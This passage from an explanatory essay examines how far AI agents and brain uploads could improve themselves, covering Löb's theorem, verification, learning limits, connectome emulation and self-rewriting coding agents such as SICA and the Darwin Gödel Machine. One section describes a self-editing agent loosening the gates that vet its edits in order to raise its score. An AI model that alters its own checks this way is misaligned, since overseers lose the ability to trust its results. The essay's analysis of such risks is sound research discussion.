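3. Together these give a proof of P. Hence □L → □P, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. By the starting assumption, □P → P. So T proves □L → P.
5. That statement is equivalent to L. T has therefore proved L, and by step 2 it proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

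If the robot's theory contained the guarantee for every possible action, it would prove every action safe, including handing out drugs at random. If the theory also proved some action unsafe, it would contradict itself. A consistent robot therefore can't give a successor blanket approval just because the successor uses the same proof system.

The robot can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be arithmetic plus some facts about the pharmacy. Let T₁ be T₀ with an extra axiom for every statement P, "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. The original robot uses T₃. Its first successor will act only on proofs in T₂, and T₃ contains an axiom for each of those proofs, so the robot can approve the successor without foreseeing what it will do. The first successor can approve a second that uses T₁, and the second can approve a third that uses T₀.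 The third can still hand out drugs, and can still approve a particular rewrite if it can work out everything the rewrite will do. But T₀ lacks the axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P", so the third successor can't give a fourth robot that also uses T₀ the general approval that it received.

A robot could start with the millionth theory in the series, and the definition would hardly be any longer, because the same rule produces each theory from the last. But the chain is always finite, and a mind that made a million trivial edits would use it up.

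### Ways round Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions in which the theories don't visibly weaken from one generation to the next, but they considered the puzzle only partly solved. Some constructions of this type allow a new kind of failure, in which each generation proves that its successor will reach the goal and leaves the work to it, so the work never gets done.

A simpler approach is to leave the part that approves changes alone. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, suggests assuming a fixed top level in the learning algorithm while everything below it becomes very powerful. The program never has to certify a new approver, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a working agent built along these lines, which can edit its tools and its editing strategy but not its outermost code. The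 approving part never improves, but this may be a small drawback, since a short, slow and well-understood checker could approve changes to a very large mind.

Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that deal in probabilities instead of certainties, as the mathematician Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to look for agents that "tile", meaning that they have no motive to change some property of themselves, so it repeats like a tile from one version of the agent to the next. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one.

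The assumptions are demanding. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation, and may not trigger another self-modification. The agent must also value its future choice as accurately as if it had already made it, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement. If the agent's estimate is off by some small amount, the result is off by at most that amount. But as the agent learned, the error would have to shrink to zero for all possible self-modifications at once, and the argument doesn't establish that it would.

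An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about mathematics, since it hasn't had time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Demski and colleagues start from a theory called logical induction, which describes how to assign reasonable probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements. They haven't yet derived a good tiling theorem from it, partly because such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything.

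These limitations matter because small flaws can compound. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers the worst case, an agent that can switch to any policy. If the agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, its performance can decline exponentially, because a bad choice may be a self-modification that makes its later choices worse.

Even a realistic tiling theorem would show only that an agent had no reason to abandon its goals or safeguards, not that it could make itself more capable. In Demski and colleagues' model, the agent already picks the action it estimates to be best, so it has no slow or clumsy reasoning to improve.

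### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. The pharmacy robot therefore can't replace proof systems with a test that correctly reports, for every possible successor, whether it would ever give out a dangerous dose.

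The reason is that such a test would also solve the halting problem. For any program Q, we can write a new one that runs Q and, if Q ever finishes, gives out a dangerous dose. Provided that Q itself gives out no drugs, the new program is dangerous exactly when Q finishes, so a perfect test for danger would reveal whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine that for every Q.

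Rice's theorem still allows a test that is right whenever it answers yes or no, as long as it may also answer "don't know". A mind could use such a test and reject every edit that gets a "don't know". The theorem also doesn't apply to a program with a limited memory and lifetime, because an examiner could in principle run it on every possible input. Schmidhuber makes the same point about a Gödel machine, which will meet only a limited number of events in its life. But checking every input may take an enormous amount of computation. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and checking a billion billion of them a second would take about ten trillion years.

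The practical answer is formal verification, which means writing programs together with proofs that they work. A digital mind could restrict itself to edits that come with such a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that the translation is correct. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, describes a trade-off in which restricting the mathematics makes reasoning easier to automate but limits how powerful and general the statements can be.

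AI has greatly reduced the human labour that made these proofs expensive. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI system that writes proofs doesn't need to be reliable, because a small proof checker rejects anything invalid and the AI can try again. By September 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude had written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*). Andrew Wiles's original proof had taken months to check by hand.

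Even if proofs became easier to produce, a self-editing mind would still need a formal description of the world to prove that an edit makes it more capable. Memory safety, which means that a program never makes errors such as reading beyond the end of a list, suits formal verification because the requirement is short, much the same for every program, and depends only on the code and the rules of the programming language. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the function that searches its files. It could prove that the new function never crashes, and that it finds the same files as the old one in half the time. To prove that the agent will now fix more bugs, it would need a formal description of the bugs people will bring it, and of how its own neural network, whose behaviour no programmer specified, will respond to them.

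CompCert has the same limitation, since a bad program is still bad after a correct translation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code, subject to checks that it compiles and runs, and notes that passing those checks does not establish capability.

A digital mind could most plausibly prove that a change is an improvement when the change leaves its behaviour the same and uses less time or memory. Sotala gives the example of an AI system that replaces an algorithm with a faster equivalent. Such gains could be large, but a new skill or a better way of learning would usually need evidence other than a proof.

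### Learning from a limited number of examples

That evidence comes from trying the edit on examples, and there are theorems about how far examples can be trusted. A learner chooses a rule from a collection of possible rules. The larger and more flexible the collection, the more likely it is to contain a rule that fits the examples by luck.

The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a learner's collection of possible rules can fit perfectly, whatever their labels. A learner that labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a degree-19 polynomial, for example, can match any labelling of 20 points, even one made by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that it will do well on the next one.

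Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply this to an agent that edits itself. Such an agent might raise the degree of its polynomials by one whenever this improves its score. Every step looks justified, but if nothing stops the process, the agent reaches a collection of rules flexible enough to fit anything. The standard guarantee is that, with enough examples, a learner will probably come close to the best rule in its collection. They prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a version that contains a single rule has no flexibility, but all such versions together contain every possible rule.

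Most layers of an AI system matter here only through their effect on this collection. A new architecture can enlarge it. A new rule for adjusting weights usually doesn't, though choosing among many such rules on little evidence can still mislead the agent. Moving to another general-purpose computer changes how fast the agent learns but not how many examples it needs.

Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule that keeps the guarantee. The agent accepts an edit only if the new version stays within a family of rules fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most K, and if its error on a separate set of examples falls by more than 2ε + τ. Here τ is the real improvement that the agent wants from each edit, and ε allows for luck. Apart from a constant factor,

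ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of separate examples and δ is the accepted chance of being misled. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 5 per cent, ε comes to about 10 percentage points, so an edit would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 points. Reducing ε to one point takes about a million examples.

The rule for accepting edits also limits how many the agent can make. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10 per cent, and each edit must cut the rate by at least one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 edits. To get below 10 per cent, it needs a larger family of rules and more data to match.

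An agent that could edit the gates might loosen them so that it could accept more edits that raise its score. Wang and colleagues accept that the gates must be fixed permanently, enforced from outside, or changed only by edits that preserve the same limit. They don't claim to have solved this problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the worry to human correction. An agent whose flexibility grows without limit may learn to behave well on the examples its developers correct but learn nothing from them about other cases.

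A program that loses the theorem's guarantee may still learn, because the guarantee covers every possible source of data, including the worst, as long as the examples are independent and the source doesn't change. Large neural networks can fit random labels, yet they often do well on new examples of real images and text, which are far more regular than the worst case. Flexibility also can't grow without limit on a fixed computer. A machine with N bits of storage can hold at most 2ᴺ different programs, and a collection of that size has a VC dimension of at most N. The guarantee therefore still holds for such a machine, but the more flexible it makes itself, the more data it may need before its own scores are reliable.

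### Ultimate limits

Even a mind with perfect proofs and plenty of data might have a limit to its intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives each a weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over all of them. By construction, no other agent can expect more reward under the same weights. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) discusses the consequence that intelligence measured this way has an upper bound. A mind could get closer to that bound by modifying itself, but it could not exceed it.

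The bound is so far out of reach that we can learn little from it about real machines. AIXI needs unlimited computing power. Hutter's limited version uses only programs up to a certain length, but may have to run all of them at every step. If the limit is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, there could be up to 10³⁰¹ programs to run.

Hutter also described a fixed program that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from an added constant that doesn't depend on the size of the case. Rewriting this program would gain almost nothing on cases large enough that the constant hardly matters. But Schmidhuber puts the constant slowdowns in such methods at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Everything a real mind could gain by editing itself would come from reducing that constant, which is what the Gödel machine was meant to do.

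Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI control, has argued that physics and the theory of computation both limit how far software can improve itself. One of the computational limits has a short proof. Suppose a program rewrites itself repeatedly with no outside input and no random numbers. Anyone who has the first version and knows the number of rewrites can reproduce the latest version by running the first. The shortest complete description of the billionth version is therefore longer than that of the first by at most about 30 bits, the space needed to write the number one billion, plus a small constant.

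This prevents a sealed program from acquiring much new information, but information in this sense is different from ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero reached superhuman play from them by computation alone. A sealed mind might likewise become a far better mathematician by working out what was already implicit in its code. But it could never work out how the neurons in a particular person's brain are connected, because that requires examining the brain.

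## What neuroscience suggests an upload could change

Making an upload would require examining a brain far more closely than neuroscientists have examined any human's so far. They have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals such as worms and flies. So evidence about what an upload could change has to come partly from models of fly brains, which are easy to edit but omit a lot, and partly from people who have taken drugs or have electrodes implanted in their brains.

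### How far brain emulation has got

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest wiring diagram to date in September 2026. It shows the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. The largest finely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. The largest such piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of that piece's roughly 16,000 cells.

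Correcting the computer's tracing of neurons used to be the main expense of mapping a brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues think better AI tracing has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. But a human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's, and its images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives before compression. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

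In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier map of the connections in a female fly's brain into a running model of 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. All the neurons have the same threshold and other settings. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which was the only number the team tuned. The connection is positive if the sending neuron probably excites others and negative if it probably inhibits them.

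Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts fire in every simulation. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, it fired in only one simulation out of 100. The researchers then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make a fly lift its mouthparts, and 10 of them did. So did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right about 87 per cent, so the ten correct predictions of movement are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

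In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body with 87 joints. A video of the virtual fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating drew millions of views. Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited result. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The virtual fly uses a handful of them, roughly as a driver uses a steering wheel and an accelerator, while separate programs trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The virtual fly's vision has little influence on its behavior, and learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing.

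Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), a team at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked very much like a fly. After the release of the male fly's connectome, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't include a full loop from sensation to movement.

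Comparing activity inside the model with activity inside the animal is a stricter test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report from a neuroscience conference, describes a virtual fly from the Janelia research campus. The model links each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, its neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies.

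Even a good model of this kind leaves out much of what an upload would need. As Mineault explains, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current they pass, how long the signal takes or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Electron microscopes also record very little about which receptors a synapse has. Researchers have had a wiring diagram for the worm since 1986, yet Zanichelli and colleagues found that simulations of the worm predict only seconds ahead and that none of them includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules. The connections in the Shiu model never change, so it can't learn. A human upload with the same limitation could perhaps follow a conversation, but it would remember none of it and could hardly run a research programme on itself.

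Computing power looks like less of a problem than it did. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second with simple spiking neurons, 10²² with the detailed electrical behaviour of each part of each neuron, and 10²⁵ with the cells' chemistry as well. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues now allow 300,000 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At the same rates, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, which is 3 to 40 times fewer than the lowest 2008 estimate. They would also need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, enough to fill 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits than arithmetic. But these lower figures assume simple neurons.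 Nobody knows whether an upload would also need the cells' chemistry, which would raise the 2008 estimate ten-million-fold.

### Changes that need no theory of the brain

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines people loading a scanned brain into a computer and then enhancing it. The enhancement might come long after the loading. Robin Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that making an emulation requires understanding how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement works. People could therefore know enough to reproduce a mind but not enough to improve it, just as someone can copy a program without being able to read its code.

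Some changes would be possible even then, because they don't require understanding how the upload works internally. The simplest is to run it faster. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of uploads, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times faster. An upload at 1,000 times human speed would therefore get its answers sooner but pay about the same for each thought. If a person took one second to reply, the upload would experience a wait of nearly 17 minutes.

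Copying and restoring need no theory either, and together they deal with most fatigue. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an upload's state at regular intervals and finding the moment when it was working best. A fresh copy from that moment would do each short task and then be deleted, freeing its hardware for the next. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so, since people lose so much time to tiredness, distraction and sleep. Hanson estimates a twofold or threefold saving from similar short-lived copies. The method depends on uploads that are willing to end this way, which is Shulman's main subject. The paper's "superorganisms" are groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

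For a longer project, Shulman would let the upload study the material first and then save a new state, so that each copy starts with what the upload learned. This works well for a job that splits into short pieces, such as checking 500 contracts against the same rules, but badly for a proof or a novel, where most of the understanding builds up during the work.

The alternative, editing out the tiredness or boredom itself, is much riskier. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists understand its other functions poorly. An edit that stopped an upload from feeling sleepy might leave it still needing sleep. A copy that restarts from a rested state avoids this problem because it never runs long enough to get tired. Boredom presumably has uses as well. A mathematician who couldn't get bored might spend a subjective century on an approach that a colleague would have dropped after a week.

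Hanson expects an upload to fall behind younger competitors within a few subjective centuries, because brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. Restoring the upload to an earlier state would bring back its flexibility but erase the experience it had gained since then.

### Imitating drugs, injuries and implants

An editor can imitate a drug only if the model contains whatever the drug acts on. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline from the spaces around neurons, so these chemicals act for longer. The Shiu model doesn't simulate lingering chemicals, so it has no setting that corresponds to the drug. Imitating the drug in a human upload would require a model of how the chemicals spread and a map of the receptors that respond to them.

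Trials in healthy people suggest that an upload would gain only a little by copying the effects of existing drugs. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in 2020 and found that methylphenidate raised test scores by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Its largest effect was on recall, at 0.43 standard deviations. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations, and dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect.

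Such drugs may not improve performance on harder tasks at all. In a 2023 study, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers each of these three drugs, and a placebo, on different days. The volunteers worked on knapsack problems, which meant choosing the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. On the drugs they spent longer and tried more moves, but the sets they chose were worth less. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

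These results don't show the limit of what chemical edits could do for an upload. A pill reaches the whole brain and the rest of the body, and doctors choose a dose that the heart can tolerate. Someone editing an upload could change one type of receptor in one region by 3 per cent and leave everything else alone. No trial in people has tested anything so precise, so we can't tell from the trials whether it would help. A living brain also adjusts to a drug over days and weeks. An upload would do the same only if its makers had modelled the slow processes correctly, and single-dose trials don't measure those.

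Injuries are easier to imitate, since an editor only has to switch some neurons off. Shiu and colleagues silenced simulated neurons in their virtual fly one at a time to see which it needed for feeding. Earlier experiments had found five types of neuron that living flies need to start feeding on sugar, and the simulation identified three of them. One of the types missed, called Usnea, probably works through neuropeptides. When the team disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in the Usnea cells of living flies, the flies behaved as if those cells were silent. So even switching neurons off can give the wrong result in a model that leaves out the relevant chemistry.

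Evidence from injuries is also one-sided, because it can show that people need a part of the brain but not that having more of it would help. A patient who can't form new memories after losing the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, shows that people need a hippocampus to form them. It doesn't follow that someone with twice as much hippocampus would remember twice as well.

Memory implants come closest to a real improvement. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. While the patients memorised pictures, the team recorded signals passing from one part of the hippocampus, CA3, to the next, CA1. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the CA1 pattern from the CA3 pattern on trials where the patient later remembered the picture. Then they stimulated CA1 with the predicted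 pattern as the patient looked at new pictures. Short-term memory improved by about 37 per cent and longer-term by about 35 per cent.

Later trials have been less striking. In 2024, Brent Roeder and colleagues tried a simpler version on 14 patients, using a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of picture. Performance changed significantly in 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, improving about twice as often as it got worse. The timing and placement of the stimulation matter. When Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without fitting the pulses to the brain's activity, memory got worse. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the side of the temporal lobe in 25 patients, and only when a program predicted that the patient was about to forget a word. This raised recall by about 15 per cent.

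Hampson's result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to edit an upload, because the team didn't need a theory of how the hippocampus stores a picture. They used a model of its inputs and outputs, and an upload would allow a far better model because every neuron could be recorded. But the groups were small, and many of these patients have poor memories because of their epilepsy, so the implant may mostly have brought them closer to normal. It also worked by helping the hippocampus do on bad trials what it already did on good ones. Going beyond a brain's own best performance would take a pattern that nobody has recorded.

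### Why evolution has not already made the change

Any simple edit that promises a cleverer brain deserves suspicion, because if the change were so beneficial, people might be expected to have evolved that way already. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) turned this reasoning into a test, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates it. A proposal becomes more plausible if there is a good explanation for why evolution hasn't already made the change. Without one, it probably has a drawback that its supporters haven't noticed.

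Energy use is one of the best explanations for why evolution didn't give humans larger or busier brains. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. For most of human history, a brain that needed more energy could have starved its owner. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. An upload has no skull and doesn't eat, so these limits wouldn't rule out a larger or busier brain. It would still have to pay for electricity and chips, but those costs needn't rise at the same points as a hunter-gatherer's energy needs did.

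It is unclear how much a larger brain would help. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. A 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found only 0.24, so size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability between people. These correlations also come from people whose neurons formed their connections during childhood, so they may not predict the effect of inserting extra neurons into an adult upload.

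Evolution couldn't have produced some improvements. No animal could have grown a silicon chip, so a calculator wired into the brain passes the test, although an upload with an ordinary calculator on its screen would get much of the same benefit. Other improvements needed more time than evolution has had. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent and starts out in 0.01 per cent of the population takes 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. Humans may therefore carry many slightly helpful variants that haven't had time to spread. But most would presumably act by changing how a brain grows, so anyone applying them to a grown brain would have to work out what that growth would have produced.

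The demands on people have changed too. Staying partly alert for predators was useful on the savannah, but it makes office work harder. An upload in a quiet virtual office could safely be much less alert to its surroundings, so better concentration is a promising target.

An upload would escape the limits set by the skull and the food supply, but it would keep any trade-offs that don't come from having a body. For example, a memory system that learns quickly tends to overwrite old memories, and protecting those memories makes it learn more slowly. Artificial neural networks have the same problem. For most features of the brain, nobody knows whether the body or a more general trade-off like this one is responsible. A commenter on *Superintelligence 22*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, worries that although brains cope well with problems animals faced in the past, such as ageing and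 bleeding, editing a mind could cause problems no animal ever faced, in parts that never had to be robust.

### Additions that nobody knows how to design

Even where the constraints that shaped the brain's evolution no longer apply, someone still has to design the improvement. An upload that wanted a larger memory could easily add a million simulated neurons to its hippocampus, but each would need thousands of connections, and no one knows which patterns of connections would store more memories and which would scramble the existing ones.

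Taking the part from a better brain doesn't solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues note that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, even though each worm has only 302 neurons. Human brains surely differ far more. A region from a gifted mathematician's upload would therefore be wired to fit the mathematician's other regions, not another person's.

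The most hopeful way to connect new neurons is to let them learn their own connections. Adults with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from a crude electrical signal that no ear ever produced, without a surgeon specifying how the brain should interpret it. An upload might learn to use additional neurons in a similar way, but that would depend on getting the plasticity rules right, and present models lack them. The brain might also ignore the new neurons, since it had managed without them. If the goal is better reasoning, it isn't obvious where to put the neurons.

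For such reasons Hanson doesn't expect anyone to reorganise uploads usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Complex brains will still be poorly understood when the first uploads arrive, so their owners will be able to adjust settings but not redesign the whole. Hanson limits the depth of the changes more than their number, since the book's economy comes to have about 1,000 useful tweaks. If each made an upload 0.1 per cent more productive and the gains multiplied, the total gain would be 2.7-fold. At 1 per cent each, it would be about 21,000-fold. The gains would surely overlap, because two tweaks that both reduce distraction can't each remove the same distraction. Hanson's conclusion that improvement will be limited therefore holds only if most tweaks are tiny or they overlap heavily. Both seem likely for a brain that evolution has long been adjusting, but neither follows from our ignorance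 of how it works.

### Finding tweaks by trying them on copies

Shulman proposes improving uploads by trial and error on a large scale, instead of by understanding how they work. The method is to give thousands or millions of copies of an upload different kinds of teaching, test them all, and use the best to start the next generation. The next step is to do the same with edits to the software. Shulman expects most of these edits to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and regards the power to delete the failures and reuse their hardware as essential. Doing this to beings that can suffer would be terrible, and people might well forbid it.

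How many copies a search would take depends on how noisy the tests are. Suppose that a tweak raises an upload's average score by 1 per cent, and that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The standard formula for the number of runs in each group, with and without the tweak, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 1)² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect, so detecting a tweak worth 0.1 per cent would take 157,000 runs in each group.

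Suppose the experimenters try 1,000 tweaks that do nothing. About 50 will cross the 5 per cent threshold by chance, half of them in the right direction, so 25 useless tweaks will look like improvements. If there were also 10 real improvements, the test would detect about eight, and three-quarters of the apparent successes would be false. A threshold strict enough to make even one false success unlikely would require about 4,800 runs in each group. If the experimenters kept the 5 per cent threshold and installed everything that passed, most of the changes to the upload would do nothing for the score and might do harm elsewhere.

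Testing 1,000 tweaks separately, with two groups of 1,570 runs for each tweak, takes 3.14 million runs. If each run is an hour-long examination, the copies together live through about 358 years. A thousand computers, each running a copy at 1,000 times human speed, would finish in a little over three hours. But on Hanson's assumption about costs, they would need about a million times the computing power of one upload at human speed.

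Comparing edited and unedited copies in pairs, starting from the same saved state and using the same random numbers, would reduce the noise. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.9, 157 pairs would be enough. But a small change in a brain's activity can grow quickly. After a few minutes the two copies may be having quite different thoughts, regardless of whether the edit is any good, and most of the advantage of pairing would then be lost.

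Speed helps most in finding faults that appear late. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year of follow-up takes just under nine hours, and 30 years take 11 days. No drug trial can follow its volunteers for 30 years before anyone else takes the drug. But the follow-up is only as realistic as the copy's surroundings. A year alone in a virtual examination room might drive even an unedited upload mad, and ordinary company at that speed requires other uploads that run equally fast.

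All these copies also come from one person, so testing an edit on 1,570 of them gives a precise answer about a single brain, while a drug trial with 1,570 volunteers in each group gives an average over many brains. Shulman expects some discoveries to work only for the person they came from and others to work for unrelated uploads too. Differences between minds hardly matter at first to an upload that only wants to improve itself, but they begin to matter as edits accumulate, because an edit that helped the original may not help the mind that earlier edits have produced.

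## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Nobody can yet test edits on copies of an upload, but researchers have run similar experiments with AI agents since 2023. Most of these agents write software, so changing their own code is an ordinary task for them. They change only the scaffold, not the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that scaffold changes are usually faster to make than model changes and easier to undo.

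In each round of a typical experiment, the model reads the code of its scaffold and records of tasks the agent failed, then writes a change to the code. The edited agent attempts a set of test tasks, and if it does well enough, it may write the next change itself. For example, an agent that often loses its place in long files might write a tool for searching them. If the tool raises its score, the next round's editor can use it to search its own code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives this overlap between doing tasks and editing itself as the reason one edit can affect the quality of the next.

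The loop also needs a way to judge changes. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb but depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and throw out bad rules. Automatic tests now do this, so an agent can run dozens of rounds without human help.

### From STOP to the Huxley-Gödel Machine

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early version of the loop. It starts with a seed improver, a short program that uses a language model to look for better versions of other programs. The improver then receives its own code. In symbols,

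Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

where Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a score for how well an improver improves other programs. Each improver produces the next, but STOP worked only on small algorithmic puzzles. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, point out that it couldn't take on general software work.

The agent SICA could edit all of its own code. In each round, the best version so far wrote the next. Half of a version's rating came from its success on test tasks, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate rose from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. At first it could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, but it soon wrote itself a tool for changing selected lines.

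SICA's scores rose unevenly. It scored 44 per cent in round 12, 27 in round 13 and 53 in round 14. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the highest of 16 such scores was probably helped by luck. But the last version still scored 51 per cent, so most of the gain was real.

SICA improved little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It could pass these to o3-mini, a reasoning model that by itself scored 87 per cent on the mathematics and 79 per cent on the science, while the agent as a whole averaged 76 per cent. Robeyns and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that the scaffold can add little where the model already does well. They suspect that crude additions meant to encourage reasoning interrupted the model's own reasoning.

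Because SICA always builds on its best version, it can get stuck with a design that is good but hard to improve. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps an archive of every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system is named after the Gödel machine but uses tests in place of proofs. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own work.

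The system usually picks a parent with a high score and few offspring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up study, give a formula for a very similar rule:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here s is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working agents it has produced. If m is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has produced four working agents gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.3 and has produced none gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to write the next edit.

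The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive, when each new agent replaced the last. It also did worse when the original agent wrote all the edits, which is some evidence that agents get better at modifying themselves as they get better at coding.

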